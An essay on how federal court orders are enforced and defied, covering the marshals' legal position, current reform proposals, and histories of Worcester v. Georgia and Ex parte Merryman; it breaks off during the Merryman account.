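# Who Defied and Who Enforced Federal Court Rulings: Four American Cases and What They Imply for Automated Government

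## How a federal court order is carried out, and by whom

Federal courts in the United States decide disputes about federal law, including those in which the defendant is a state or the federal government itself. Judges issue written decisions but depend on other people to carry them out, for example by opening a cell, a gate or a school door. These people seldom work for the judge, but they usually comply without resistance. Officials did resist in four confrontations, in Georgia in 1832, Maryland in 1861, Arkansas in 1957 and Alabama in 1963, and the outcome depended on who would act and on whose command. Software can now do some of the work officials used to do, which raises a newer question about how court orders will be carried out.

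### From the decision to the open door

In a hypothetical case, federal agents arrest Adams and lock him in a federal detention center run by a warden named Burke. Adams's lawyer asks a federal trial judge for a writ of habeas corpus, a written court order requiring whoever holds a prisoner to bring the prisoner to court and justify the detention. The government's lawyers fail to persuade the judge that any law allows the government to keep holding Adams.

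The judge now writes an opinion, which gives her reasons, and a one-sentence order that Burke shall release Adams by noon on Friday. Newspapers tend to report the two as one, but only the order tells anyone to do anything, and its form affects whether an official who ignores it risks punishment. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on law and policy, explains the differences in *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025). An injunction orders a named person or body to do something or to stop doing it, and an official who ignores one risks punishment. A declaratory judgment, which pronounces a policy unlawful, carries no such risk, and neither does a vacatur, which cancels the policy. If officials go on applying a cancelled policy, the challengers must return to the judge for an injunction before she can punish anybody. Like an injunction, the order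 to Burke names a person and an act.

The government may appeal, and a higher court may suspend the order during the appeal. If the higher court upholds the decision, it normally sends the lower court a mandate, the formal instruction to carry out its decision, rather than contacting the jailer directly. The judges and clerks there must then act before any order reaches the detention center. This step is close to a formality between federal courts, but in 1832 the lower court was a state court, and its cooperation could not be taken for granted.

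If nobody suspends the order, it still has to reach Burke, who is the right person to name because she has custody of Adams. An order addressed to the attorney general would depend on further instructions being passed down to the warden. In most modern lawsuits, the government's lawyers receive the order electronically and pass it on, but traditionally it is delivered by a U.S. marshal, the federal officer who serves and executes federal court orders. Once the order is delivered, Burke cannot claim later that she did not know about it.

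Burke tells a records clerk to close the file and an officer on the shift to fetch Adams and unlock the door. The clerk and the officer are the hands in the case, meaning the people who carry out an order or block it by refusing, as distinct from those who give commands. Usually both comply and Adams goes home. Even Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group critical of the second Trump administration, conceded in *U.S. Marshals Service and Judicial Independence* (2025) that the administration had obeyed the overwhelming majority of court orders against it.

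Suppose Burke's superiors tell her to keep him. On Friday afternoon a marshal comes to the gate. He carries a gun and can make arrests. Under the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, he also has a sheriff's powers when he executes federal law within a state, and his agency "shall command all necessary assistance to execute its duties". The old name for such assistance is the posse comitatus, the civilians a marshal or sheriff may summon to help enforce the law. But Burke has guards, and if she ran a fort she would have soldiers. A marshal with six deputies will not fight his way through either. Only a larger force could, and the largest is commanded by the president, who may use troops under statutes that were very important at Little Rock.

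Disobeying a court order is contempt of court, and the judge's remaining option is to punish it with a fine or jail. She may begin with an attachment, an order to seize a person who has disobeyed a court and bring that person before it. The marshals carry out the attachment, and they also make the arrest if she sends Burke to jail, so both steps depend on the same officer whom the guards have just stopped at the gate.

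### Hamilton's reassurance

Alexander Hamilton described this weakness in *Federalist 78* (1788), before the federal courts existed. He was writing during the debate over ratifying the Constitution, in answer to people who feared judges with life tenure. The executive, he wrote, holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse. The judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and needs "the aid of the executive arm even for the efficacy of its judgments". Hamilton meant this to reassure his readers, since judges without soldiers or money could do them little harm.

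When a governor resists a federal court, the president is outside the dispute and can choose whether to help the court. But when the president's own department resists, the court needs help from the organization it has just ruled against. Of the four confrontations, only the one in Maryland was of the second kind.

David Noll, a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive* (2025) that courts have enforcement tools that work without the executive branch's cooperation, such as penalties that involve no arrest and deputies appointed by the judge. He thinks many observers overlook these tools when they assume that courts depend entirely on the executive because the marshals belong to it. How far he is right depends a good deal on the marshals and on what happens if they are ordered not to act.

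### The marshals' double position

Congress created the first marshals in 1789. The U.S. Marshals Service, which dates from 1969, answers to both the courts and the attorney general. By statute, its "primary role and mission" includes the duty to "obey, execute, and enforce all orders" of the federal trial courts, the courts of appeals and two specialized courts. The Supreme Court is not on that list, although a broader clause covers all lawful writs and orders issued under the authority of the United States. The Service is also, by law, a bureau of the Department of Justice "under the authority and direction of the Attorney General". Judges have no part in choosing its director or in choosing or removing the marshals who execute their orders. The president appoints the director and a marshal for each judicial district, with the Senate's consent, and can remove a marshal. When a marshal's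 post falls vacant, the attorney general may choose someone to fill in.

If the president or the attorney general told the marshals to ignore a court order, Just Security's *When the Executive Defies the Judiciary* argues that they would still be legally bound to execute it, because Congress fixed their duty and they swore an oath to the Constitution. It quotes Nicholas Parrillo of Yale, who says that calling off the marshals "would flagrantly violate the statute". A defender of the unitary executive theory, which gives the president direct authority over everything done inside the executive branch, might reply that Congress cannot put one of his bureaus partly beyond his control. That reply seems weak, because control over a bureau does not include permission to use it to break a valid court order. But a marshal at Burke's gate has a more pressing worry than constitutional theory, which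 is that the president, rather than the judge, can dismiss him.

Parrillo's 2018 study of contempt cases against the federal government, as CRS summarizes it, found that presidents have historically complied with federal court orders and have not told marshals to leave contempt orders unenforced. The Maryland case of 1861 is hard to reconcile with the first part of that finding. It is consistent with the second part only because soldiers kept the marshal out, so nobody needed to tell him to stop.

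A smaller conflict has already come up over the Trump administration's decision to let marshals make immigration arrests. After that decision, Edmond Chang, the federal judge who chairs the criminal law committee of the Judicial Conference (the courts' policymaking body), wrote to judges across the country. FEDagent's *Judicial Conference Concerned About USMS Expansion into Immigration Enforcement* reports his worry that marshals could arrest people whom a court had just released. If the government had an immigration claim against Adams, the marshal who delivered the order could arrest him minutes later, and both acts would be part of the marshal's job.

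If the marshals did obey an order to stand down, Just Security finds three legal grounds on which a judge could appoint someone else. The All Writs Act lets federal courts issue the writs they need to protect their jurisdiction. Courts also claim an inherent power to secure the means to do their work. And under Rule 70 of the civil procedure rules, if a party disobeys a final judgment requiring a specific act, the judge may have another person do it at that party's expense. With Adams, the judge might appoint a retired officer, accompanied by a locksmith. The argument is respectable, but when Just Security published it in 2025, no court had tried it on a president who had called off the marshals. Its proponents admit that the appointee could end up in an armed standoff with federal officers, and Noll's deputies would face the same guards. Hamilton was therefore a little too sweeping about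 the law, since judges can find other agents, but about right on the force, since those agents would be few.

In May 2025, Cory Booker and four other Democrats introduced the *MARSHALS Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate, which would move the Marshals Service into the judicial branch as a bureau. The Chief Justice would appoint the director and the district marshals. A board made up of the Chief Justice and the Judicial Conference, with the director as a nonvoting member, would supervise the director and could remove him. The marshals would keep hunting fugitives for the Justice Department only if the attorney general asked and the director agreed. Booker's office gave the motive as the possible "weaponization" of the marshals by the president (*Booker, Schumer, Padilla, Schiff, Raskin, Swalwell, and Johnson Introduce Bicameral Bill*). OPB (2025) traced the design to the board that runs the Capitol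 Police and doubted that the bill would pass. In June 2026, two bill trackers still listed the Senate and House versions as in committee (wtfvote.us, *MARSHALS Act*; PolicySoup, *MARSHALS Act*).

The bill would settle whom the marshals answer to, but it would not add marshals, so Burke's guards would still outnumber them. It would also give the Chief Justice an armed national police agency, and Hamilton had asked his readers to trust judges because they had no such force. Supporters can fairly answer that a few thousand marshals are not an army. Still, the objection is serious, and it rests on the same separation of powers that the sponsors want to protect.

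Most of the other proposals concern protecting judges, which is also the marshals' job. In its 2025 letter, CREW asked the judiciary to consider taking back both protection and the enforcement of orders, and argued that a judge should never have to fear losing her guards because of a ruling. By October 2026 the group was asking for less. CREW's *Growing judicial security risks deserve innovative solutions* would leave protection mainly with the marshals, add a security office inside the judicial branch, and let the Chief Justice arrange for state, local or private guards in an emergency. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, suggested a commission to study transferring judges' security, according to The Daily Record's *Dozens of federal judges describe intensifying threats in new report* (2026). The Supreme Court's own police took over guarding the justices'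 homes in the spring of 2026, and the Court wants to more than double the force of some 200 officers, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court's security upgrade fits the world it helped make* (2026). The Justice Department called any suggestion that the marshals would stop protecting judges "not only absurd but wrong", in a statement that The Washington Times (2025) printed. The statement does not settle who would go to Burke's gate to enforce an order.

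### Disobeying, declining to help, disagreeing

When people say an official "defied the court," they may mean any of three things. Burke disobeys the order if she has received it and keeps Adams locked up. The county sheriff declines to help enforce it if the marshal asks for twenty deputies and the sheriff says they are busy. The attorney general disagrees with the opinion, but has not defied the court, if he or she calls the ruling a disgrace on television while Burke releases Adams.

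Disobedience is the simplest to judge, because a mistaken order binds as firmly as a sound one. Burke may therefore be in contempt even with a correct reading of the law. Colorado Lawyer's *No One Is Above the Law* summarizes the Supreme Court's decision in Walker v. City of Birmingham (1967) as a rule to comply first and challenge later. In an April 2025 opinion that CRS quotes, a federal trial judge restated the rule, writing that people must obey an order "no matter how erroneous it may be" until a court reverses it.

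Whether it is wrong to withhold help depends on who withholds it. A marshal who refuses to help breaks the statute that governs his job. The sheriff probably breaks no law by refusing, because the Constitution generally stops federal authorities from conscripting state officers. For that reason, Just Security advises judges to let any state officer they appoint refuse. The president's duty is harder to settle. The Constitution requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, but the order names Burke, not him, and Americans have argued since Andrew Jackson's time over how far a president is obliged to act on an order addressed to someone else.

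Disagreeing with a ruling is lawful. The Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute's *Threats to the Independence of the Federal Judiciary* (2026) treats criticism of decisions as protected speech but counts defiance of orders among the threats to the courts. It is harder to tell disagreement from defiance when the government releases Adams but keeps holding two hundred others on the same legal theory. On a narrow view, that is still disagreement, since the order freed only Adams and the others can bring their own cases. The Supreme Court took a much broader view in Cooper v. Aaron, the 1958 Little Rock case, saying that no state official "can war against the Constitution" without breaking his oath. Colorado Lawyer extends the point to officials of every branch. Lawyers still dispute how far Cooper goes, but nobody disputes that Burke must release Adams.

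To find out what happened in a real confrontation, one has to ask whom the court ordered to act and whether the order reached them, who disobeyed and on whose command, and who, if anyone, enforced the order and who sent them. It also helps to ask who on either side could have refused but did not. ABA Journal's *Could courts run out of options if federal officials defy court orders?* quotes law professors Trevor Morrison and Richard Pildes, who observe that defiance by the executive "is not a simple, one-time-only decision". Each further day of defiance may draw in more officials, including marshals, who must either break the law themselves or stop. At the detention center, those officials would be the clerk, the officer with the key, the guards at the gate and, by Friday evening, the marshal.

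## Worcester v. Georgia (1832): an order addressed to a state court that would not obey

In March 1832 the Supreme Court ordered a Georgia court to reverse its conviction of Samuel Worcester, a missionary serving four years at hard labor for living among the Cherokee without the state's permission. The Georgia court refused to accept the order, and Worcester stayed in prison for another ten months. His jailers and the judge whom the Supreme Court expected to free him all worked for Georgia, though popular accounts blame President Andrew Jackson.

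The Cherokee farmed land in northern Georgia that the United States had guaranteed to them by treaty, most clearly in the Treaty of Holston of 1791. Georgia relied on an 1802 agreement in which it gave up its western lands and the federal government promised to extinguish Indian title inside the state once it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. Norgren and Shattuck (1978), in *Limits of Legal Action*, observe that the Cherokee, who were not a party to the 1802 agreement, obstructed it simply by living up to their treaty. In 1827 the Cherokee adopted a constitution modeled on the federal one. Georgia's legislature responded by annexing their land and annulling their laws, and white miners moved in after the discovery of gold in 1829.

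Jackson, who had just become president, withdrew federal troops from the gold fields at Georgia's request. His secretary of war wrote to the Cherokee that the president would not interfere with the state. In 1830, after a House vote of 102 to 97, Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorized Jackson to offer eastern tribes land in the West. Norgren and Shattuck write that this left the Cherokee with war or the courts. The Cherokee chose the courts and hired William Wirt, a former attorney general and a political enemy of Jackson.

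### The hanging of George Tassel

Wirt's client in the first case was George Tassel, a Cherokee whom a Georgia court had convicted of murdering another Cherokee on Cherokee land. Wirt appealed, and the Supreme Court sent the trial judge a writ. According to *For Their Own Good*, an article in The New Republic by then-Justice Stephen Breyer, the judge sent the writ to Governor George Gilmer. Gilmer forwarded it to the legislature with a message that he would disregard any such order and resist its enforcement "with whatever force the laws have placed at my command". The legislature resolved that Georgia would not become a party to the case and authorized the execution to proceed. Georgia hanged Tassel two days later.

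The judge, the governor, the legislators and the sheriff could each have delayed the hanging, but none of them did, and once the prisoner was dead no court could release him. Wirt concluded that he could not rely on Georgia's courts and sued the state directly in the Supreme Court on behalf of the Cherokee Nation. At the argument he raised the problem of enforcement himself, urging the justices not to refuse a case for fear that nobody would carry out their decree, and not to assume that the president would fail in his duty.

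In March 1831 the majority dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation" and could not sue as a foreign state. He also doubted whether a court could properly control Georgia's legislature and restrain its use of physical force. But he suggested that the Court might rule on Cherokee land rights "in a proper case with proper parties".

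### Arrest, conviction and prison

A Georgia statute of December 1830 soon produced such a case. It barred white people from living in Cherokee country after March 1, 1831, unless they had a license from the governor and swore an oath to uphold the state's laws. Violators faced at least four years at hard labor. The statute also authorized the governor to raise a force with the power to make arrests, the Georgia Guard. Justia, an online law library, prints the text with the Court's opinion.

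On March 12, 1831, Georgia authorities arrested Worcester, a Vermont minister who was translating the Bible at New Echota, the Cherokee capital. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, a state judge released him because he was the local federal postmaster and so lived there under federal authority. Gilmer then persuaded officials in Washington to dismiss him as postmaster. Berutti's *The Cherokee Cases* (1992) attributes the dismissal to Jackson personally. Either way, it is the only act by which the Jackson administration directly helped put Worcester in prison.

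The Guard came back on July 7 and arrested Worcester and ten others, including Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor. Worcester posted bond and moved to a mission in Tennessee to escape further harassment, leaving behind his wife and a sick daughter. When the daughter died, he went home to his wife, and the Guard arrested him a third time. The commander released him for the time being after hearing why he had returned. Even members of the Guard evidently had some discretion, but none of them used it to end the prosecution.

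In September a jury in the superior court of Gwinnett County convicted all eleven men. Gilmer offered a pardon to any who would take the oath, and nine accepted. Worcester had already told the governor that the oath would be perjury for a man of his opinions. He had been sent to Georgia by the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, and one of its officers had warned him that the Cherokee would probably make no stand if he left. Worcester and Butler refused the pardon and went to the state penitentiary at Milledgeville, which gave Wirt his test case.

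### What the Court ordered, and whom

The Supreme Court needed the trial record from Georgia to review the conviction. Wilson Lumpkin, who had succeeded Gilmer as governor, told the legislature that he would disregard what he called unconstitutional requisitions, and the state sent nobody to argue its side. The Court still received the record because John G. Park, the clerk of the Gwinnett court, certified a complete copy under that court's seal. His certificate appears in the Project Gutenberg text of the case. This was an ordinary part of Park's job, but without it the justices would have had much less to work with. Justice Henry Baldwin dissented partly because he thought the Georgia court itself, rather than its clerk, should have returned the record. Marshall replied that neither the statute nor the Supreme Court's own rule required the judge's signature.

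Marshall delivered the opinion on March 3, 1832. He held that the Cherokee Nation was a distinct community, that the laws of Georgia "can have no force" in its territory, and that the Constitution gave only the federal government authority to deal with the Cherokee. Georgia's statute and Worcester's conviction under it were therefore void.

The judgment matters more here than the opinion before it, for the same reason that the order to Burke mattered more than the judge's reasons. It reversed Worcester's conviction, declared that the Georgia court should have accepted his defense, dismissed him from the case, and directed that "a special mandate" go to the Gwinnett superior court "to carry this judgment into execution". DocsTeach's *Supreme Court Mandate to Carry the Judgment into Execution* transcribes the companion judgment for Butler, which the National Archives holds and which has the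 same terms. Neither judgment contains an instruction to the president, a federal marshal, the governor or the keeper of the penitentiary. Both left the release of Worcester and Butler to the court that had sent them to Milledgeville.

On March 17, as Breyer recounts, the missionaries' lawyers took the mandate to the Gwinnett court and requested their clients' freedom. The court refused and would not record anything, including its refusal. Because the Supreme Court reviewed state courts through their written records, the lawyers had no entry to appeal from. They did get permission to swear an affidavit describing what had happened. They then turned to Lumpkin, who also refused to release the men or put anything in writing. That November, he promised the legislature "the most prompt and determined resistance" to what he called a federal usurpation.

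Strictly speaking, only the Gwinnett court disobeyed an order addressed to it. The keeper at Milledgeville had a commitment from a Georgia court that was valid as far as he could tell from his papers, and nobody with authority over him had withdrawn it. The mandate did not name Lumpkin, though he defied the Supreme Court in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Why the Court could go no further

Section 25 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 gave the Supreme Court its power to review state courts. The Federal Judicial Center's *Landmark Legislation* counts it among the act's most controversial provisions, and the drafters limited this power. Under the wording reprinted in U.S. Reports, the official edition of the Court's decisions, justices who reversed a state court would normally send the case back for a final decision. They could finish the case themselves and "award execution", meaning order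 an officer to carry out the judgment, only if they had already sent it back once. According to the summary of Martin v. Hunter's Lessee (1816) in U.S. Reports, the Supreme Court may therefore decide a case for good and award execution after a state court refuses its mandate once.

Under the statute, the justices therefore first had to give the Gwinnett court a chance to obey. They could send a marshal to Milledgeville only after that court had refused and Worcester's lawyers had brought the refusal back to Washington.

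After Georgia refused to obey, Worcester's lawyers could not ask the Supreme Court for anything more until its next session. Maulden (2001), in *Let Them Enforce It*, writes that the Court had adjourned before Georgia announced its refusal. Maulden was an undergraduate when he wrote it and gets some other details wrong, but the timing is plausible because the refusal came two weeks after the decision. According to a note in an annotated text of the *Judiciary Act of 1789* (2021), from 1826 the Court's annual session opened on the second Monday in January, which in 1833 was January 14.

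Berutti argues that the justices departed from their normal practice by not preparing an order to federal marshals, because they knew Jackson would probably ignore it and did not want to give future presidents an example of a successful veto over the Court. The justices may well have been relieved to avoid the confrontation, but section 25 is enough to explain the missing order, because it required them to send the case back on a first reversal.

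Worcester also lacked the remedy that Adams used in the hypothetical case, a writ of habeas corpus from a federal judge. The 1789 act allowed federal judges to issue the writ, but lawyers generally understand it to have covered only people in federal custody, and Georgia held Worcester in its own prison at Milledgeville.

Even if the Court had cleared all of these obstacles, a marshal arriving at the penitentiary would have faced the Georgia Guard and a governor who had promised resistance. In Congress, Thomas Foster of Georgia argued that neither the Court nor the president could "command a posse sufficient to carry" the judgment into effect. His colleague Augustin Clayton said the judgment would not be enforced until Georgia was "a howling wilderness". Foster was right that the Court could not command such a force, though he may have been wrong about the president, who had an army.

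### Whether Jackson defied the Court

The best-known sentence connected with the case is Jackson's supposed reply to the decision, "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it." Horace Greeley, a newspaper editor, printed the line in 1864, thirty-two years later, citing George Briggs, who was a Massachusetts congressman in 1832. Nobody has found a record of it from the time of the decision. *What Really Happened in Worcester v. Georgia?* (Vladeck, 2025) calls it "almost certainly apocryphal".

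On April 7, 1832, Jackson wrote to his friend John Coffee, a brigadier general, that "the decision of the supreme court has fell still born" and that the Court could not coerce Georgia into yielding to its mandate. This was accurate, since the refusal in Gwinnett County had come three weeks earlier, and Jackson plainly did not regret the outcome. He did not announce any refusal of his own in the letter, because nobody had ordered him to act.

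Vladeck builds his argument on that point. Neither Jackson nor the federal government was a party to the case, which concerned the validity of a Georgia criminal law, so a taunt about enforcement would have made little sense. He concludes that citing Worcester as a precedent for presidential defiance goes against both the historical record and common sense. He is right on the law, because Jackson did not disobey the Court. Critics can accuse him at most of declining to help it, and even that accusation is weak, since his help would have been needed only after a second order, which the Court never issued.

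The evidence that Jackson would have declined to enforce the judgment is still strong, though some of it is hearsay. On March 9, eight days before the Georgia court refused the mandate, the New York Daily Advertiser reported Jackson as claiming that he had as much right to give the Court orders as it had to make him execute its decisions. At about the same time, a Philadelphia paper reported that he would not help carry out the judgment. Justice Joseph Story, who had voted for Worcester, told his wife that Georgia would probably resist and that he did not believe the president would interfere.

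Jackson's conduct is better evidence than the newspapers. He had withdrawn the troops from the gold fields and said that states could extend their laws over everybody within their boundaries and that he had "no authority to interfere". His administration had removed Worcester's legal protection at a governor's request. Historians often add his July 1832 veto of the national bank, in which he wrote that the Court must not control Congress or the president. The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jackson was explaining why he could judge for himself whether a bill was constitutional, and vetoing a bill is not refusing to carry out a court's judgment.

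Jackson's own statements weaken the defense that he stayed out of Worcester because he had no clear power to act. That defense has some support. An article in The Conversation notes that the Force Bill of 1833 was the first law to give federal marshals clear power to enforce federal law against a resisting state. Berutti is inconsistent about whether the president's duty to see the laws faithfully executed applied in this case. He opens his article by calling enforcement Jackson's constitutional duty, but later says that no such duty arose without an order to the marshals. According to Breyer, however, Jackson began to say in the winter of 1832–33 that he would carry out any decision the Supreme Court might make. The Force Bill was still only a proposal then, so his new position came from a change in his politics rather than in the law.

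### Nullification and the release

The change began in South Carolina, which adopted an ordinance on November 24, 1832, declaring the federal tariff void within its borders. The ordinance prohibited appeals to the Supreme Court on the subject and threatened to punish anyone who tried to appeal as if for contempt of court. Jackson had fought for the tariff, and he responded on December 10 by proclaiming that a state's power to annul federal law was "incompatible with the existence of the Union". He also asked Congress for the Force Bill.

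This made Georgia an embarrassment to Jackson. Its officials had been annulling federal treaties for years with his approval, and the United States Telegraph, a newspaper, wrote that only a supporter of Jackson or of his chosen successor, Martin Van Buren, could see any essential difference between the two states. Jackson also needed to keep Georgia from joining South Carolina. If Worcester's lawyers went back to the Supreme Court in January, the justices could order their judgment enforced, and Jackson would then have to send a marshal against Georgia in the middle of the crisis or break his new promise.

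Lumpkin had his own reasons to settle. Many people outside Georgia were criticizing the imprisonment of two clergymen, and Jackson had now threatened force against a neighboring state for a similar offense. According to The Conversation, Jackson's allies persuaded Lumpkin to pardon the two missionaries. Lumpkin got the legislature to repeal the law under which the jury had convicted them, and then he needed them to accept a pardon.

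Friends of the governor visited Worcester in prison and offered him immediate and unconditional release if he dropped his suit. The American Board advised him to accept, reasoning that the Court had already declared his right to be free and that he would gain little from more litigation and more time in prison. The missionaries' own lawyers also pressed them to accept, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia. On January 8, 1833, Worcester told Wirt to stop all proceedings, and he wrote to Lumpkin that he had not changed his views on the principles involved. When he heard that the governor took this as an insult, he apologized in a second letter and left the matter to "the magnanimity of the State". Lumpkin signed the release on Monday, January 14, the day the Supreme Court was due to reconvene.

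Breyer counts the outcome as a victory for the Court and cites the historian Charles Warren, who thought its authority stood higher at the opening of the 1833 session than it had for fifteen years. That seems generous, because the Gwinnett court never accepted the mandate and Lumpkin released the two men as an act of mercy after receiving an apology. The Court did have some effect, since the prospect of a second order from Washington almost certainly pushed Lumpkin toward a settlement. But as Maulden points out, Georgia's leaders could say that they had acted voluntarily and had never recognized the Court's jurisdiction. Because of the settlement, Jackson also never had to show whether he meant what he was now saying about enforcing the Court's decisions.

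### What the ruling did not prevent

In the twentieth century Worcester became a foundation of the law of tribal sovereignty, and tribes still rely on it against state governments. It did very little for the Cherokee of the 1830s. The judgment concerned two prisoners, so a Georgia court that obeyed it would have had to release only Worcester and Butler. Marshall's reasoning covered all of Georgia's laws over Cherokee land, but someone would have had to enforce it case by case in the same state courts. The Georgia Guard jailed Cherokees for celebrating the decision, according to The Conversation. In State v. Foreman (1835), Tennessee's high court allowed that state to apply its criminal law to Cherokee territory as well.

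The Cherokees' allies were already giving up. Justice John McLean had written a separate opinion in Worcester's favor, but in 1832 he told a Cherokee delegation to expect nothing from the ruling and encouraged them to sign a removal treaty. Wirt advised John Ross, the principal chief, against another lawsuit.

On December 29, 1835, a few hundred people signed a removal treaty at New Echota on behalf of a nation of more than 17,000. Ross was in Washington, asking for federal protection. Nearly all the other Cherokee protested that the treaty was a fraud, but the Senate ratified it by a majority of one. Jackson ordered its enforcement. He forbade the Cherokee to assemble to discuss it, and he told officials to show Ross his letter and then have no further communication with him about the treaty. Jackson had earlier seen no authority to interfere with Georgia to uphold the older treaties, but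 he was prepared to use federal troops to carry out this one.

General John Wool, who commanded those troops, reported that the Cherokee were almost universally opposed to the treaty. Many refused rations and clothing from the government because they feared that accepting them would count as consent, and lived on roots and the sap of trees. Wool called the scene "heartrending", but he wrote that if it were up to him he would move every Indian the next day, to get them away from white men who were waiting to strip them of everything they had. Lumpkin, the governor who had kept Worcester in prison, became one of the commissioners who carried out the treaty.

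In 1838, when Van Buren was president, the U.S. Army entered the Cherokee Nation, rounded up almost all of its people and marched them to what is now Oklahoma. About one in four died.

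## Ex parte Merryman (1861): a marshal turned away at a fort

The Army arrested John Merryman, a Maryland landowner, in May 1861. Because federal soldiers held him, a federal judge could issue a writ of habeas corpus, a remedy Samuel Worcester had lacked. A marshal delivered the writ to the responsible general the day after the arrest, but the general did not bring Merryman to court. The judge, Chief Justice Roger Taney, then ordered the marshal to seize the general for contempt, and the soldiers at Fort McHenry would not let the marshal in. This time the people who resisted the court worked for the president, Abraham Lincoln, and lawyers still disagree about whether Lincoln defied it too.

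### Lincoln's order of April 27

After Virginia voted to secede on April 17, 1861, Union troops could reach Washington only through Maryland, a slave state where many people sympathized with the Confederacy. Two days later a mob in Baltimore attacked a Massachusetts regiment on its way to the capital, causing the first deaths of the Civil War. According to Bruce Ragsdale's *Ex parte Merryman and Debates on Civil Liberties During the Civil War* (2007), Governor Thomas Hicks feared more violence and authorized the destruction of railroad bridges between Baltimore and the North. Hicks later denied it. Secessionists also cut telegraph lines to Washington.

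In a letter on April 27, Lincoln authorized Winfield Scott, the commanding general of the Army, to suspend the writ of habeas corpus if he met resistance on or near the troops' route between Philadelphia and Washington and public safety required it. The officer in command where the resistance occurred could also suspend the writ. Suspending the writ lets the government hold prisoners without justifying each detention to a judge. The Constitution permits it in cases of rebellion or invasion but does not say who may order it. Lincoln issued no proclamation and did not notify the courts.

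### From Saturday to Tuesday

At two in the morning on Saturday, May 25, soldiers entered Merryman's house in Baltimore County and took him from his bed. He was president of the county commission, and the Army suspected him of being an officer in a secessionist militia that had helped destroy the bridges. According to *Ex Parte Merryman*, by the law lecturer Seth Barrett Tillman (2015), Major General Keim of Pennsylvania authorized the arrest. Colonel Yohe and his men carried it out, and Yohe had two junior officers take the prisoner to Fort McHenry, near Baltimore. General George Cadwalader, who commanded the military district, had not ordered the arrest, but he now had custody of Merryman, so the writ would go to him, as the order in the hypothetical case went to Burke.

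The Army let Merryman see lawyers within hours but refused to show them the warrant or order for his arrest. Two of them, George Gill and George Williams, took a petition to Taney's home in Washington the same day. Taney was eighty-four and best known for his 1857 opinion in Dred Scott, where he wrote that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not keep slavery out of the western territories. He privately sympathized with the South. Like other justices of his time, he also sat as a trial judge, and his circuit included Maryland. He chose to hear the case in Baltimore so that Cadwalader would not have to leave the area of his command.

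Taney issued the writ on Sunday. Thomas Spicer, the clerk of the circuit court, signed it, and the marshal, Washington Bonifant, served it on Cadwalader at five in the afternoon. The writ required the general to bring Merryman to court at eleven the next morning and explain why he was holding him, but it did not order Merryman's release.

On Monday Cadwalader sent an aide, Colonel R. M. Lee, with a written answer but did not produce Merryman. He wrote that Merryman was accused of treason, held a post in a militia company that possessed federal arms, and had declared himself ready to cooperate with the rebellion. He added that the president had authorized officers to suspend the writ in such cases, and asked the court to wait until he had instructions from Lincoln. Taney refused and ordered an attachment against the general for contempt, "in refusing to produce the body of John Merryman".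 According to the Maryland State Archives, the attachment required the marshal to bring Cadwalader to court by noon the next day and warned that he would fail to do so at his peril.

Bonifant reported on Tuesday that he had sent in his name at the fort's outer gate and that a messenger had returned to say there was no answer to his card. "I was not permitted to enter the gate," he told the court. According to a newspaper account that Tillman cites, Bonifant explained that his deputy, a Mr. Vance, had made the trip. Tillman places the visit on Tuesday morning, while Ragsdale's chronology puts it on Monday.

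By then a large crowd had gathered outside the courthouse, and Taney's grandson helped him through it. Taney told the packed courtroom that the marshal had the power to summon a posse comitatus but would meet "a force notoriously superior to the posse", as Civil War Months (2021) quotes him. He therefore excused the marshal from trying again. Taney said he would have punished Cadwalader with a fine and imprisonment if Cadwalader had come.

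Andrew Ridgely, a prominent lawyer, volunteered in the courtroom to organize a posse and free Merryman, but Taney gave no order to do so. A posse would have been weaker than the fort's garrison. It would also have come from Baltimore, where a mob had attacked Union soldiers five weeks earlier, and an assault on a federal fort would have looked like part of the rebellion. Bonifant was also unlikely to lead one, since he was a founder of Maryland's Republican party and Lincoln had appointed him that April. The legal scholar Charles Fairman later called the trip to the fort a "token attempt".

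### Who may suspend the writ

Taney gave his reasons aloud on Tuesday and on June 1 filed a written opinion, which Teaching American History's *Ex Parte Merryman* reprints. His main argument was that only Congress could suspend the writ, because the suspension clause is in Article I, in a list of limits on what Congress may do. Article II, which sets out the president's powers, does not mention suspension.

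Taney supported the inference with history. English monarchs had once jailed people without giving reasons, and Parliament had taken that power from them after a long struggle. By 1861 only Parliament could suspend the writ in England, and he thought it absurd that Americans would have given a president more power over personal liberty than the Queen had. When President Thomas Jefferson wanted a suspension to deal with Aaron Burr's conspiracy, he asked Congress for it. Chief Justice Marshall had written in 1807 that if public safety required a suspension, "it is for the Legislature to say so", and Justice Joseph Story took the same view in his treatise on the Constitution.

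Taney also objected to the arrest itself, writing that the officers should have taken their evidence to the federal prosecutor, who could have asked a judge for a warrant. He noted that the judge, the prosecutor and the marshal all lived in Baltimore, a few miles from Merryman's home, and that until then only the Army had obstructed a federal court in Maryland. This part of the opinion makes the state sound rather calm, though bridges had burned there the month before. The officers may well have doubted that a Maryland jury would convict a man like Merryman, as the historian James McPherson believes the government later did.

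The opinion also answers a question Jackson never had to face over Worcester, whether a president must help enforce a court order that names somebody else. Taney held that a president's duty to see the laws faithfully executed requires him "to come in aid of the judicial authority" when a court meets resistance too strong for it.

Lincoln left no record of a direct reply, but he defended himself in a message on July 4, 1861, to the special session of Congress he had called. He argued that the Constitution does not say who may suspend the writ and that the clause plainly exists for emergencies, so the framers could not have meant the danger to "run its course, until Congress could be called together". He thought he had acted legally, but he also defended the suspension in case he had not. A third of the states were resisting all federal law, and he asked whether "all the laws, but one" should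 go unexecuted to avoid violating that one. He left Congress to decide whether to legislate.

Attorney General Edward Bates gave a fuller legal defense in an opinion dated the next day. He agreed that only Congress could take away the courts' power to issue the writ. But he argued that the president had to suppress rebellion, which meant arresting rebels, and so could suspend the privilege of the writ for the people he arrested. The Army could then keep a prisoner even if a judge issued the writ. Bates also wrote that the president and his officers were justified in refusing to obey a writ in such cases, because the courts had no jurisdiction to review the president's executive acts. He noted that Congress could impeach a president who abused the power.

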